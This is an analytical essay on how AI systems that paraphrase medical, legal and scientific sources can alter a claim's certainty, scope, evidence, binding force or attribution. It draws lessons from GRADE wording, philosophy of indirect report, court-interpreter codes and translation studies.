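# Fidelity duties for AI systems that paraphrase authoritative sources

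## The epistemic status of a claim, and how a paraphrase can change it

Many people now learn what is in a scientific paper, a medical report or a court judgment from an AI system's restatement. A patient pastes the findings of a chest X-ray into a chatbot and asks for plain English. A carer asks whether a new study means her father should change his tablets. A tenant asks what an appeal court decided about deposits, and reads the answer instead of the judgment. In each case the AI system is an *intermediary*, meaning that it conveys the content of a source to a reader by quoting, translating, paraphrasing, summarising or combining. The sources are *authoritative*, meaning that readers rely on them because of who issued them or how their authors produced them.

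A paraphrase can keep a source's facts and still mislead by changing how certain they sound. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. A radiologist had noted extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone and offered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease, as one possible explanation among others. A language model, Qwen3 (8B), dropped the hedge when it paraphrased the sentence and attributed the space to the disease. A clinician who relied on the paraphrase could start treating a condition that nobody had diagnosed. Most of the five models in the study were one and a half to two times as likely to raise a text's expressed certainty as to lower it.

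The *epistemic status* of a claim is how its source presents it: how certain it is, what supports it, what cases it covers, what, if anything, it requires or recommends, and whose claim it is. A *fidelity duty* is an obligation to preserve that status in the paraphrase or tell the reader where it has changed. Codes for court interpreters already contain a strict version of this duty. It is harder to say whether an AI intermediary owes a similar one.

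### Five parts of one sentence

Here is a constructed sentence about a drug that does not exist:

> In adults over 65, drug D may reduce falls, according to two small trials.

The word "may" expresses the claim's *certainty*. Its *evidential basis* is two small trials. Its *scope*, meaning the population, conditions, place and time to which it applies, is adults over 65. Its *attribution*, meaning whose claim it is, is to the people who ran the trials. *Binding force* is the degree to which a claim requires, recommends or permits an action, and this claim has none because it only reports a finding. Linguists call words such as "may" and "according to" *epistemic markers* because they signal how sure a writer is or what a claim is based on. A marker that weakens the writer's commitment, as "may" does, is a *hedge*.

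The table below changes one part at a time and leaves the rest alone.

| Part changed | Altered sentence | What a reader would wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | In adults over 65, drug D reduces falls, according to two small trials. | The trials settled the matter. |
| Evidential basis | In adults over 65, drug D may reduce falls, according to clinical research. | A substantial literature exists, and the "may" is ordinary scientific caution. |
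| Scope | Drug D may reduce falls, according to two small trials. | The trials covered adults of every age, so a 45-year-old with poor balance has the same reason to hope. |
| Binding force | Adults over 65 should take drug D, which may reduce falls, according to two small trials. | Somebody has weighed the benefits against the harms and costs, and advises the drug. |
| Attribution | In adults over 65, drug D may reduce falls, according to the health ministry, which cites two small trials. | A public body has examined the trials and vouches for the finding. |

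In the original, the phrase "according to two small trials" gives both the basis for the claim and its attribution, so a paraphrase that omits it loses both. Readers of a chatbot's answer would then naturally guess that the claim is the chatbot's own.

A paraphrase can also express less certainty than its source, as "Nobody knows whether drug D affects falls" does. An eighty-year-old woman who reads that sentence may never raise the drug with her doctor, even though it was worth discussing.

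Ordinary English doesn't specify how much more certain "reduces" is than "may reduce", but medicine has a published scale. The GRADE system (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), widely used to rate evidence and recommendations in health care, has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2019) matches wording to these levels for reports of systematic reviews, which are structured searches and syntheses of all the studies on a question. Under this guidance, reviewers use an unqualified verb for high certainty ("the treatment reduces falls"), "probably" or "likely" for moderate certainty, and "may" for low certainty. For very low certainty, they state outright that the effect is uncertain. On this scale, a paraphrase that deletes "may" raises the claim two levels, from low certainty to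 high.

Their example is a review of waiving fees for cataract surgery. Uptake nearly doubled (a risk ratio of 1.94, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.14 to 3.31), but the certainty of the evidence was low. A reviewer who reported the increase but not the low certainty would leave readers believing that waiving fees raises uptake, which the evidence does not establish.

The scale works less well for readers who have never seen it. Santesso and colleagues surveyed 110 producers and users of reviews, most of them specialists in review or guideline methods, and some objected that "may" could simply mean "may or may not". If specialists complain of this, a patient is unlikely to understand the word to mean "low certainty". Nearly everyone who answered the question also agreed that a statement of findings should convey both the size of an effect and the certainty of the evidence for it. Size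 is part of a claim's content, so turning "reduces falls slightly" into "reduces falls" is a different fault from changing how firmly the source makes the claim.

### Recommending and suggesting

GRADE also provides the clearest example of binding force. When a guideline panel is confident that an intervention does more good than harm, it makes a strong recommendation, usually worded "we recommend". If the balance is probably favourable but appreciable uncertainty remains, the panel makes a weak recommendation, which many panels prefer to call conditional, and writes "we suggest". The two verbs are close in meaning in everyday prose, and a writer might swap one for the other to avoid repetition.

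The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) explains how strong and weak recommendations in a guideline lead to different conduct. With a strong recommendation, most patients would want the treatment and only a small proportion would not. Most should receive it, and a health service may use adherence to the recommendation as a measure of performance. With a weak recommendation, a majority would still want the treatment but many would not, and the clinician must help each patient reach a decision that fits that patient's own values. Policy makers should expect substantial debate before they act on a weak recommendation.

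Suppose a panel writes "for adults over 65 at risk of falling, we suggest drug D", and an AI intermediary paraphrases this as "guidelines recommend drug D for adults over 65 at risk of falling". A patient who reads this concludes that almost anyone in her position would take the drug, when the panel had concluded that many would decline it. Her doctor, reading the same paraphrase, may skip the conversation that the panel's wording calls for. A paraphrase that used "must" would be a cruder overstatement, because the Handbook warns clinicians, insurers and courts never to treat recommendations, even strong ones based on good evidence, as dictates.

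Panels generally make strong recommendations only when the certainty of the evidence is high or moderate, as Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) write in *Core GRADE 7*, but there are exceptions in both directions. Schünemann and colleagues describe a form of advanced lung cancer for which high-quality trials show that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extends life by a few months but causes considerable side effects. A panel might well make only a weak recommendation there, because patients will differ on whether the extra months are worth the side effects. For a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who is bleeding into the brain, a panel may strongly recommend measures to restore clotting on low-quality evidence, because the alternative is so dangerous. An intermediary that guesses the strength of a recommendation from the quality of the evidence, or the reverse, will get cases like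 these wrong.

GRADE also assigns the two jobs to different groups. Systematic reviewers rate the evidence and normally stop there, and a guideline panel then considers what to do. The paraphrase in the fourth row of the table above turns a finding about falls into advice to take a drug, so it not only strengthens the wording but also adds a recommendation that nobody deliberated over.

Copying the verb exactly may not be enough. *"Might" or "suggest"?* (2012) reports an experiment in which medical residents in Canada and the United States received recommendations in one of three wordings: "we recommend" and "we suggest"; "clinicians should" and "clinicians might"; or "we recommend" and "we conditionally recommend". The residents then chose a course of action for a hypothetical patient. No wording was clearly superior at conveying the strength of the advice. Guideline writers often deal with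 this by printing a key to the verbs, but a paraphrase usually copies the verb without the key. The *European Society for Organ Transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment of chronic lung allograft dysfunction* has such a key, a table that explains what each verb should mean to patients, clinicians and policymakers.

### Three neighbouring faults

A change of epistemic status is easy to confuse with other errors in AI answers, such as falsehood. Suppose a source says that drug D may reduce falls, based on two small trials, and an AI system writes "drug D reduces falls, according to two small trials." If a large trial next year shows that the drug does reduce falls, the sentence will be right about the drug but will still misreport the small trials. If the drug turns out to be useless, a paraphrase that kept the "may" will still have been faithful to the source,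 even though the source suggested a benefit the drug doesn't have.

Inventing a claim is different from changing a claim's status, which means presenting the source's own claim differently. If neither trial counted fractures, an intermediary that writes "drug D may reduce falls and hip fractures" has added a claim that has no counterpart in the source. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Dropping "in adults over 65" leaves the wording of the finding intact but extends it to forty-year-olds, for whom the trials provided no results.

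Miscalibration concerns a model's confidence in its own answers. A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right. Suppose a well-calibrated model, trained on everything written about drug D, puts the chance that the drug works at 90 percent. That may be an excellent estimate, but it doesn't answer a user who asked what two small trials found. Belem and colleagues therefore treat expressed certainty as separate from both factuality and calibration. Their measure compares the certainty of the paraphrase with the certainty of the source, regardless of whether the claim is true.

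### Four kinds of rendering

The kind of rendering a reader has been promised determines how much of a claim's status the reader can expect it to preserve. A writer who quotes directly promises the source's own words. This is the strictest promise about form, but it does little to protect the claim's status, because the writer can quote "reduce falls" accurately and omit the "may" that came before it.

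Readers of an indirect report ("the researchers found that...") don't expect the source's exact wording, but they do expect the claim to be one the source commits to. Readers of a summary expect the main points and accept that most of the text will be missing, but they don't expect the omissions to change the points that remain. If a trial report devotes a page to the weaknesses of its method, a summary may drop the page, but it must then state the result in a way that reflects those weaknesses.

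A multi-source synthesis states what several sources support together, which no single source contains. If one small trial found fewer falls and another found no clear difference, "the evidence suggests a modest benefit" is the judgment of whoever combined them, not of either research team. A synthesis therefore needs its own level of certainty. Counting sources is a poor way to set it, because five web pages that repeat the same two trials still provide only two trials' worth of evidence. Systematic reviewers have explicit procedures for rating a body of evidence. A chatbot can move from quotation to summary to synthesis within a paragraph without telling the reader, who can easily miss that a claim is no longer a source's own.

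### Samesaying

Most AI paraphrases are indirect reports or summaries built from them, so it matters what makes an indirect report correct. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave an influential answer in 1968.

His starting point was a puzzle in logic. Venus is the Evening Star, so one would expect to be able to swap the two names in any sentence without turning a truth into a falsehood. Yet "Scott said that Venus is an inferior planet" may be true while "Scott said that the Evening Star is an inferior planet" is false. The words after "that" look like ordinary words doing their ordinary work, and they do not behave that way. Davidson (1968), in *On Saying That*, proposed that such a sentence is really two utterances run together. "Galileo said that the earth moves" comes apart into:

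> Galileo said that.
> The earth moves.

In "Galileo said that the earth moves", the word "that" points to the reporter's own next utterance, much as "this" points to something in "this is a joke". The report is true if some utterance of Galileo's and the reporter's utterance of "The earth moves" make the two of them *samesayers*. The reporter's English words need not match Galileo's Italian, but they must have the same import when the reporter says them as Galileo's had when he said his.

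Davidson thought that more than one report could pass this test. He regarded reporting as a kind of translation, even between two speakers of English. If a man says there is a hippopotamus in the refrigerator, then explains that it is roundish, cost a dime and makes good juice, at some point a reporter does better to write "orange". Beyond a certain point, no fact determines which of several reports with different meanings is the right one.

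Davidson observes that when someone reports "Jones asserted that Entebbe is equatorial", the reporter's own utterance has to match Jones's in content but need not match it in mode. Jones asserted the content, while the reporter may only be displaying it. Whether plain "said" allows the same mismatch depends, Davidson writes, on "how much of assertion we read into saying". This matters for hedged claims, because a researcher can hedge in two ways. If she writes "drug D may reduce falls", the hedge is part of the content, and a report that drops it fails the test of samesaying. If she writes "we conjecture that drug D reduces falls", she hedges by conjecturing the content rather than asserting it. A reporter who then writes "she said that drug D reduces falls" has matched the content exactly but turned a conjecture into an assertion. Samesaying alone does not settle whether that report is correct.

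Cappelen and Lepore (1997), in *On an Alleged Connection between Indirect Speech and Theory of Meaning*, attack the assumption, which they find in Davidson's followers and opponents alike, that "A said that p" is a true report exactly when p gives the semantic content of what A uttered. On their evidence, a report can be true without matching that content. If a man says "I bought a pair of Bruno Magli shoes and then I ate lunch", it is true to report that he said he bought the shoes. If a politician describes an economic programme at length, a journalist can truly report that he said he will cut taxes, even if no sentence of the speech means that. A professor who is asked whether Alice passed and answers "I didn't fail any students" can truly be reported as having said that Alice passed. A report can also match the content and still be wrong. If Benson tells his class that a fortnight is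 two weeks, "Benson said that two weeks are two weeks" has the same content, provided the two expressions are synonyms, but it misreports what he taught.

Cappelen and Lepore also conjecture that, for any word in any utterance, there is a true indirect report of the utterance that contains neither that word nor a translation of it. Whether a report is true depends on the situations of the original speaker and the new audience, and competent speakers judge this case by case. Cappelen and Lepore keep Davidson's notion of samesaying but broaden it.

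The conjecture is only that a report that omits some of a speaker's words is true in some contexts, so it does not license deleting hedges such as "may". In the examples of omission offered for it, the shorter report commits the speaker to less than he said. A man who says that he slapped someone hard in the face is committed to having slapped him, so a report that he slapped him adds nothing to his claim. Deleting "may" or "in adults over 65" from a trial's conclusion, however, commits its authors to more than they wrote. A workable first test for a paraphrase is therefore whether it commits the source's writers to anything the original did not. This explains why trimming an adjective is usually harmless and trimming a qualifier often is not.

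Two replies from 1998 defend the stricter link between content and report. *What is meant by 'what is said'?* argues that the link is plausible if "saying" is understood roughly as Paul Grice understood it, as distinct from what a speaker merely implies. *Semantic theory and indirect speech* defends a version restricted to what a literal utterance literally says. These disputes are about what a theory of meaning should explain, and the stricter side may well be right about that. But a reader who asks a chatbot what a guideline advises is relying on the looser everyday practice, in which whether a report is correct depends partly on how the reader will use it.

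The gap that Davidson left open between a sentence's content and what its author does with it has mattered outside philosophy. On October 4, 2002, a week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force in Iraq, the US Director of Central Intelligence published an unclassified White Paper on Iraq's weapons. Officials had adapted its key judgments from a classified National Intelligence Estimate completed three days earlier. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the two. Where the estimate read "We judge that all key aspects" of the biological weapons program "are active", the White Paper kept the claim and cut "We judge that". It also omitted an admission that the agencies had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile. The Department of Energy, where the intelligence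 community's nuclear experts worked, had dissented on the purpose of some aluminum tubes, but the White Paper attributed this view only to "some". The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank, had already found "striking differences" between the texts, and the committee concluded that removing the caveats misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. The estimate's errors about Iraq's weapons were a separate failure. The intelligence officer in charge told the committee's staff that he had asked the drafters to avoid "we" for purely stylistic reasons, since nobody yet knew under whose name the paper would appear. He also said he thought the heading "key judgments" made the status of the contents clear. A 1998 white paper on the same subject had used "we" only once, but had kept "probably" and "the evidence strongly suggests".

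## The court interpreter's duty to alter, omit and add nothing

A court interpreter may not cut "We judge that" from a sentence to make it read better. When a witness says "I think the car was blue", the interpreter has to include the "I think". American codes for court interpreters state this rule in very similar words. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Code of Ethics*, which condenses the standards for interpreters in federal courts, requires them to render speech and documents "without altering, omitting, or adding anything". Interpreters swear an oath before they begin and serve as officers of the court, and a Nevada court can remove from its list an interpreter who breaks the rules.

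### An exact record and an equal footing

Nevada Courts' *Code of Professional Responsibility Commentary* gives the rule two purposes: to make the English record reflect precisely what a person with limited English said, and to put that person on an equal footing with people who understand English. The exact record protects the judge, the jury and the other side, who usually have only the English to rely on, while equal footing protects a defendant who needs to follow his own trial.

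In Nevada, equal footing means that the listener should understand as much as an English speaker of the same education and intelligence would. If the judge's instructions would have baffled the defendant in English, they may baffle him in Spanish too. Under Indiana Courts' *Interpreter Code of Conduct and Procedure & Disciplinary Process* (2021), an interpreter may not simplify a statement even when she believes the listener cannot follow it. The listener can ask the judge or a lawyer to explain, and the interpreter translates the question. She also may not tone down, improve, summarise or edit anything, so she must keep the register of obscenities and scholarly phrases.

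The duty to alter, omit and add nothing does not require word-for-word translation. Nevada Courts reject literal renderings that distort the meaning. In *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2025), California Courts ask interpreters to find an equivalent for a saying such as "When it rains, it pours", and to translate it literally only if the other language has none.

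California's guide is especially concrete about details an interpreter might be tempted to tidy up. If a witness describes a "very large, gigantic, enormous car", the interpreter keeps all three adjectives. She does not convert 20 kilos into pounds, and she keeps the double negative in "It was not abnormal". She also keeps false starts, fragments, repetitions and fillers. She leaves an ambiguous answer ambiguous, and if the other language makes that impossible, she asks for clarification before interpreting it. Spoken Mandarin, for instance, uses the same word, *tā*, for "he" and "she", so an interpreter working into English may have to ask which the witness means.

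The interpreter must also preserve mistakes. If a lawyer gets a date wrong in a question, she passes on the wrong date. Indiana's rules forbid her to correct a witness's testimony, even when the error is obvious, or to supply what she thinks the witness meant. Correcting a mistake would hide it from the lawyers and the judge, who could otherwise deal with it, and from a jury, which might want to weigh it.

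The duty to alter, omit and add nothing is broad enough to protect the epistemic status of testimony without mentioning it. Suppose a witness says, "My brother told me the man left at ten." If the interpreter omits "My brother told me," the English still reports that the man left at ten, but the witness now appears to know this firsthand. A lawyer who hears only the English would have no reason to object to it as hearsay.

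### What interpreters do when they cannot comply

Interpreters mishear, get tired and meet words they do not know, so the codes include procedures for correcting errors. An Indiana interpreter who notices her own error while the witness is still on the stand must identify herself and correct it at once. If she notices later, she asks for a conference with the judge and the lawyers and corrects it on the record. When somebody else alleges an error during a jury trial, the lawyers raise it out of the jury's hearing. The judge decides whether the error matters, takes evidence on the right interpretation and amends the record if necessary.

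California's guide gives interpreters this wording for correcting themselves: "When the witness said 'house,' they meant to say 'cottage.'" This attributes the interpreter's mistake to the witness, who said the right thing. "The interpreter said 'house'; the witness said 'cottage'" would avoid that.

Interpreters must also disclose doubts about their competence as soon as they have them. Nevada Courts give the example of an expert witness who appears unexpectedly and uses technical terms. The interpreter should ask for a short recess to study the vocabulary, and tell the judge if that will not be enough. The *Florida Rules for Certification and Regulation of Spoken Language Court Interpreters* cover a harder case, in which a judge orders an interpreter to translate a sound recording on the spot. The interpreter should comply, but state on the record that she cannot certify the translation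 as accurate.

When an interpreter has not heard or understood something, she asks. California Courts tell her never to guess and never to interpret an answer she has only partly heard.

The interpreter also has to keep her own words separate from the witness's. She speaks for the witness in the first person, so when she says "I was at home", it means the witness was at home. If she said "I didn't hear that" about herself, the transcript would read as if the witness had trouble hearing. She therefore calls herself "the interpreter" whenever she speaks for herself. If the witness asks her "Do I have to answer that?", she interprets the question for the court and lets others answer it.

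Florida, California and Indiana let a court interpreter depart from the duty to alter, omit and add nothing, but not silently. In Florida she must refuse a request, even from a court officer, to alter or omit what someone has said on the record, unless the court directs otherwise on the record. California is more permissive in civil cases. If a lawyer instructs her not to interpret objections, she can announce that she is expected under the standards to interpret everything and that she is leaving the objections out at that lawyer's request. Indiana bans summaries unless the court orders one, for example of a private exchange between the judge and the lawyers.

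### What hedges do to listeners

Some of the earliest evidence that rules about fillers and hedges matter comes from *The Power of Language* (1978), by Conley, O'Barr and Lind. They taped more than 150 hours of criminal trials in Durham County, North Carolina, and noticed a style of testimony full of hedges ("I think", "sort of"), hesitations ("uh", "well"), intensifiers ("very", "definitely"), polite forms and statements spoken with rising intonation, like questions. Poor and uneducated witnesses used this style most, and women used it more than men, so the researchers called it "powerless".

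They then had actors record one witness's testimony in that style and again with most of its features removed, making both versions with a male and a female witness. Ninety-six undergraduates each heard one recording and rated the witness from −5 to +5. The woman scored 3.70 for truthfulness in the plain style and 1.88 in the "powerless" one, and the man scored 4.24 and 2.86. Ratings of the woman's intelligence fell from 2.57 to −0.23.

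Conley and colleagues regarded the two versions as factually identical, but their examples differ slightly in content. When a lawyer asks how long the witness waited for an ambulance, the "powerless" answer begins "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes." The plain answer begins "Twenty minutes." It omits "it seems like" and "about" as well as "uh", so a rough estimate from memory becomes a definite figure. Listeners' greater trust in the plain witness may have been partly a reasonable response to a more confident claim. This makes tidying by an interpreter worse, because it would change the evidence as well as the impression the witness makes.

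The experiment also varied hedges, hesitations and the other features together, so it cannot isolate the effect of a hedge. Hosman and Wright (1987), in *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation*, tested only hedges and hesitations in a simulated trial. Speakers who used few of either got the highest ratings for authority and attractiveness, and the features also affected how guilty listeners thought the defendant was.

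In *Well…ah…* (Hosch, Mendoza and colleagues, 2000), Hispanic mock jurors heard a prosecution witness testify either in English or in Spanish through an interpreter, and the witness either hedged and hesitated or did not. When the testimony was interpreted, jurors convicted 47% of the time if it had no hedges or hesitations and 34% of the time if it did. An interpreter who removed a prosecution witness's hedges and hesitations could therefore help to convict someone without changing the facts of the story.

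The size of that effect is uncertain. It depended on the juror's dominant language, so the gap of 13 percentage points is an average over groups that reacted differently. Most of the jurors also knew enough Spanish to follow the witness's original testimony, including the hesitations. Jurors with no Spanish would have had only the interpreter's version, so the experiment is a poor guide to how they would have voted.

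An interpreter also cannot protect a defendant by tidying everyone's testimony equally. Removing hesitations makes witnesses for either side more convincing, so it helps whichever side's witnesses hesitated more.

### What interpreters do in practice

Interpreters often fall short of the rule, mainly by changing the style of testimony. *How faithfully do court interpreters render the style of non-English speaking witnesses* (Hale, 2002) studied Spanish–English court proceedings and found that interpreters tended to get the content of answers right but constantly changed the style, which sometimes helped the witness and sometimes hurt him. The linguist Susan Berk-Seligson played recordings of interpreted testimony to listeners, who found a witness more credible when the interpreter had dropped hedges and hesitations or added polite forms, and less credible when the interpreter had added signs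 of hesitation.

*Specialised Experts in Court* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 certified Mandarin–English interpreters in Australia interpreted a simulated drug-trafficking trial over Zoom. The researchers randomly assigned each interpreter to *consecutive* or *simultaneous* mode, and to sound alone or sound with video. In consecutive mode the interpreter waits for the speaker to finish, and in simultaneous mode she talks while the speaker is still talking. Two raters scored how well each interpreter preserved ten features of manner, including hedges, fillers, linking words such as "so", and the Mandarin particles that show a speaker's attitude.

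Interpreters in consecutive mode preserved manner better than those in simultaneous mode (p = .003). Indiana requires consecutive mode for testimony and keeps simultaneous mode for a defendant who is listening to the proceedings, so on this evidence its rule requires the more faithful mode for testimony that enters the record. More experienced interpreters also tended to score higher, with correlations of .375 for lawyers' questions and .444 for the defendant's answers. Specialised training did not correlate significantly with accuracy, although in their conclusion Yi and colleagues credit "formally trained interpreters" with higher accuracy. The study provided little evidence about certification because 48 of the 50 interpreters held the same grade.

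The results table gives p = .016 for the difference between sound alone and sound with video, which is below the usual threshold of .05, but the text describes the difference as non-significant. The other figures in the same row are consistent with .016, so the error is probably in the text. If so, interpreters who could see the speaker did better, and a court that relies on telephone interpreting has a reason to reconsider it.

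The scores combine all ten features, so they do not show how often interpreters dropped hedges. The scoring is also lenient about dropped hedges. When a defendant said "I think" and the interpreter turned the sentence into a flat statement, the raters could give partial credit for getting the meaning across. A test of whether the rendering commits the speaker to more than he said would count it as a failure.

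Most of the interpreters accepted the duty, and 82% said in a questionnaire afterwards that they would actively reproduce such features. Those who left things out gave different reasons. One, with the lower grade of certification, had dropped many of the "likes" and "uhs" because "we weren't sure if they mattered". Another, working simultaneously, knew the rule but had no time to follow it. Even an interpreter with 12 years in court said she kept hesitations in "unless they interfere with clarity", an exception that none of the codes makes. Leaving them out for clarity can keep a lawyer from noticing that a witness was unclear and asking him to clarify.

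### Is the neutral interpreter a fiction?

Critics say these codes assume a *conduit* model, in which the interpreter turns Spanish into English and adds nothing, and they object that no human being works like this. The publisher's description of *The Discourse of Court Interpreting*, a book based on recorded proceedings, stresses that interpreters make choices that influence the exchange to varying degrees. An interpreter has to decide whether a Mandarin particle with no English counterpart expresses doubt, politeness or irritation, and there is no rule she can follow to decide.

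Interpreters' repeated failures do not by themselves refute the duty. Referees miss fouls and are still obliged to call them. The codes include procedures for correcting the record, which would be unnecessary if interpreters were expected never to fail. The Australian results also support the view that people can meet the standard to varying degrees, since accuracy was higher among experienced interpreters and those who had time to think. If preserving manner were impossible, neither experience nor time should have made much difference.

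The objection is stronger where languages do not match. Federal Judicial Affairs Canada points out that many Indigenous languages have no words that allow one-for-one translation of Canadian legal concepts, and that interpreters may have to depart from the direct interpretation that courts prefer. An interpreter who needs four sentences to explain "bail" has added something. She cannot owe the court a literal equivalent that does not exist, but she can tell the court that the term has none and ask permission to explain it, as Nevada's commentary advises. Nevada also lets a court allow exceptions to the whole code when effective communication requires them. In these cases, the interpreter still has a duty to be open about the change.

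Other critics think that interpreters should do more than convey words, even when they could stop there. Social scientists use the term *cultural brokerage* for sharing knowledge of a culture to prevent a misunderstanding. If a witness lowers his eyes out of respect and the jury takes it for guilt, an interpreter who understands the gesture may feel obliged to speak up. NAJIT (2016), the American association of judiciary interpreters and translators, addresses this temptation by saying that the interpreter's job is to convey the message accurately and completely, never to make the listener understand it. Indiana's code is slightly more flexible. It allows an interpreter to explain certain gestures with a cultural meaning, and it requires her to warn the court when a concept may confuse the person she is interpreting for. After such a warning, the court, not the interpreter, decides what to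 do.

Accuracy also cannot fully achieve the codes' aims. *Mock jurors’ perceptions of children testifying via a language interpreter* (2022) reports experiments in which 302 English speakers and 464 Spanish speakers listened to interviews with a 7-year-old and a 14-year-old. Even verbatim interpretation changed how the listeners perceived the young witnesses. A perfectly faithful interpreter would therefore still not put those witnesses on a fully equal footing, though she would have removed the one source of distortion in her control.

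The complaint is harder to answer when a court believes the interpreter is a conduit, because the court will then take the English for the witness's own words. The court reporter usually takes down only the English, so if the interpreter leaves out an "I think", it will also be missing from the transcript that an appeal court reads years later. This is a good reason for courts to keep recordings of the original speech and let people challenge an interpretation. It is not a reason to ask less of interpreters, because the people who rely on the transcript would then be misled more often.

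### Court guidance on AI translation

In *Machine Translation*, written for the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which advises American state courts, Spulak (2025) says courts should never use machine translation in the courtroom, including Google Translate and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Nor should they use it to convey legal or procedural information unless a professional has reviewed the translation. Spulak would allow staff to use it outside the courtroom to direct someone to the bathroom, make a referral or get a first idea of what a visitor needs, but warns that such exchanges can quickly turn serious. "Where do I file this?" sounds like a request for directions, but a wrong answer could cause someone to lose a legal right.

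Part of the case for this line is out of date. The guide's accuracy figures come from a 2021 study of Google Translate on hospital discharge instructions, which found 94% accuracy in Spanish and 55% in Armenian. They are weak evidence of the error rate of a model released in late 2026. Another part of the case does not depend on error rates. The American Translators Association, which Spulak quotes, observes that a reader who does not know both languages will never know whether the machine guessed right. NCSC staff saw this happen in a pilot project where the software kept translating "court" as various kinds of sports courts. Visitors were confused, and the court's employees could not see why, because they did not speak the language on the screen. A better system would make fewer such errors, but it would not help employees spot the ones that remained.

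Spulak's safeguards respond to that problem. Courts should tell people that a machine produced the text and that they can ask for a human, and should obtain informed consent before using the machine in person. They should record the system's inputs and outputs and give people a way to complain. A professional legal translator should review any machine draft of a form, an instruction or a transcript. These are recognisably an interpreter's supporting duties, assigned to the court instead of the individual interpreter.

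The match is weakest on disclosure. An interpreter flags a word when she is unsure of it. A court website's general warning that automatic translation can contain mistakes doesn't show visitors which sentences may be wrong. In 2011 guidance that Spulak cites, the US Department of Justice strongly discouraged machine translation even where an agency adds such a disclaimer.

Few courts had made much use of AI translation by 2025. Of the eleven state language-access managers who answered an NCSC survey, only one reported any use of machine translation, and that was for live English captions. Activity since then has mostly concerned written translation. A May 2025 webinar by the NCSC and the Thomson Reuters Institute dealt with translating documents and did not cover live interpreting in detail, and NCSC's *Navigating AI in court translation* offers Orange County's AI-assisted translation project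 as an example for court leaders. General rules on AI are still provisional. In New York, the Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts (2026) attached to its annual report an interim policy on the courts' own use of AI and a model rule on generative AI in court papers.

### What carries over to an AI system asked to summarise

A user who asks an AI system for a summary wants something the codes forbid interpreters to provide. The closest parallel is Indiana's exception, under which the court may order a summary and everyone who hears it knows that it is one. A user's request similarly permits an AI system to leave things out, but not to strengthen the claims that remain.

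The two purposes in Nevada's commentary explain why the ban on omission can be dropped for chatbot summaries. An interpreter's English becomes the record, whereas a reader who doubts a chatbot's summary of a guideline or judgment can open the original. A patient who asks for plain English also wants more than equal footing, because she hopes to understand more than she would have from the source, and a rule against simplifying would defeat that purpose. But if she does not open the original, she depends on the summary as a juror who doesn't speak Spanish depends on the interpreter, and the rules against adding and altering protect her in the same way.

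| Interpreter's duty | What becomes of it in a summary |
|---|---|
| Omit nothing | Lapses, except where an omission would make the remaining claims more certain, broader or more binding |
| Do not simplify | Lapses for vocabulary and sentence structure |
| Add nothing | Holds for everything the summary attributes to the source |
| Alter nothing | Holds for certainty, evidential basis, scope, binding force and attribution, but not for wording |
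| Keep ambiguity | Holds, though the summary may say outright that the source is unclear |
| Keep fillers and false starts | Lapses for most written sources, which have none; hedges stay |
| Correct your own errors | Holds, but may reach the reader too late |
| Disclose doubts; ask, don't guess | Holds, at the sentence where the doubt arises |
| Mark your own voice | Holds, and needs more care than in court |

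For AI systems, the duty to "alter nothing" might not cover a source's factual mistakes, because a reader alone with a chatbot has no judge or opposing lawyer to catch them.

An AI system has less excuse than an interpreter for altering what a source says. The interpreters who dropped hedges in simultaneous mode did so because the words went by in a split second. A system summarising a document has the whole text and can check its draft against the original before the user sees anything. Checking is also more important for the system, because a user may read its answer, close the window and act on it, whereas an interpreter who realises her mistake an hour later can usually still correct it with the same judge and lawyers.

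The interpreter's duty to ask instead of guessing needs some adapting for AI systems. A chatbot that has found only the abstract of a trial report is like an interpreter who heard half an answer. It can look for the full report and, if it cannot get one, tell the user that the summary is based on the abstract. If it fills in the missing conditions from what such trials usually involve, it is guessing, which California tells interpreters never to do.

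It is harder for a chatbot than for an interpreter to show whose claims it is making. Everyone in the courtroom knows that an interpreter's words belong to the witness unless she announces otherwise, but a chatbot's answer has no such default. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Drug D may reduce falls, according to two small trials. It is worth considering if you are over 65." The second sentence is the chatbot's own advice, but a reader could easily take both for the researchers' view. The chatbot could mark its advice by writing, "The researchers do not say who should take it; my own suggestion is to ask your doctor," just as an interpreter marks her own remarks by referring to herself as "the interpreter."

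## Changes of modality in translation

An interpreter working between English and Spanish can keep a witness's "I think" because both languages have a phrase for it. Even a plain sentence can be harder to interpret into Turkish. For "the man left at ten", the interpreter normally has to choose between two past-tense endings, one for events the speaker vouches for directly and the other for events the speaker has heard about or inferred. The English sentence doesn't mark this distinction. Translators of written texts face similar differences between languages, and they also change how certain or binding a claim is when the target language doesn't require it.

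Translation scholars call such changes *shifts*. Catford (1965), in *Translation Shifts*, defined them as "departures from formal correspondence" between two languages. Two expressions correspond formally if they fill roughly the same place in their languages, as the English "belongings" and the Spanish *efectos personales* do. *Introducing Translation Studies* (Munday 2016) gives the example of a translator who turns "he searched through my belongings" into *examinó mi bolso*, "he examined my bag". The translator could have used *efectos personales*, so the shift was a choice. It narrows the search from the speaker's belongings to one bag.

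Sometimes the translator cannot keep the grammatical form of the source. Catford quotes a passage in which the Russian writer Alexander Herzen asks what a man called Beltov did in ten years. Herzen first uses *delal*, a neutral form of the verb "do", and then *sdelal*, which marks the action as completed. English verbs have no form that does this, so Catford translates the two questions as "What did Beltov do?" and "What did he achieve?" The word "achieve" expresses the completion that Russian marks in the verb form, and the reader loses almost nothing.

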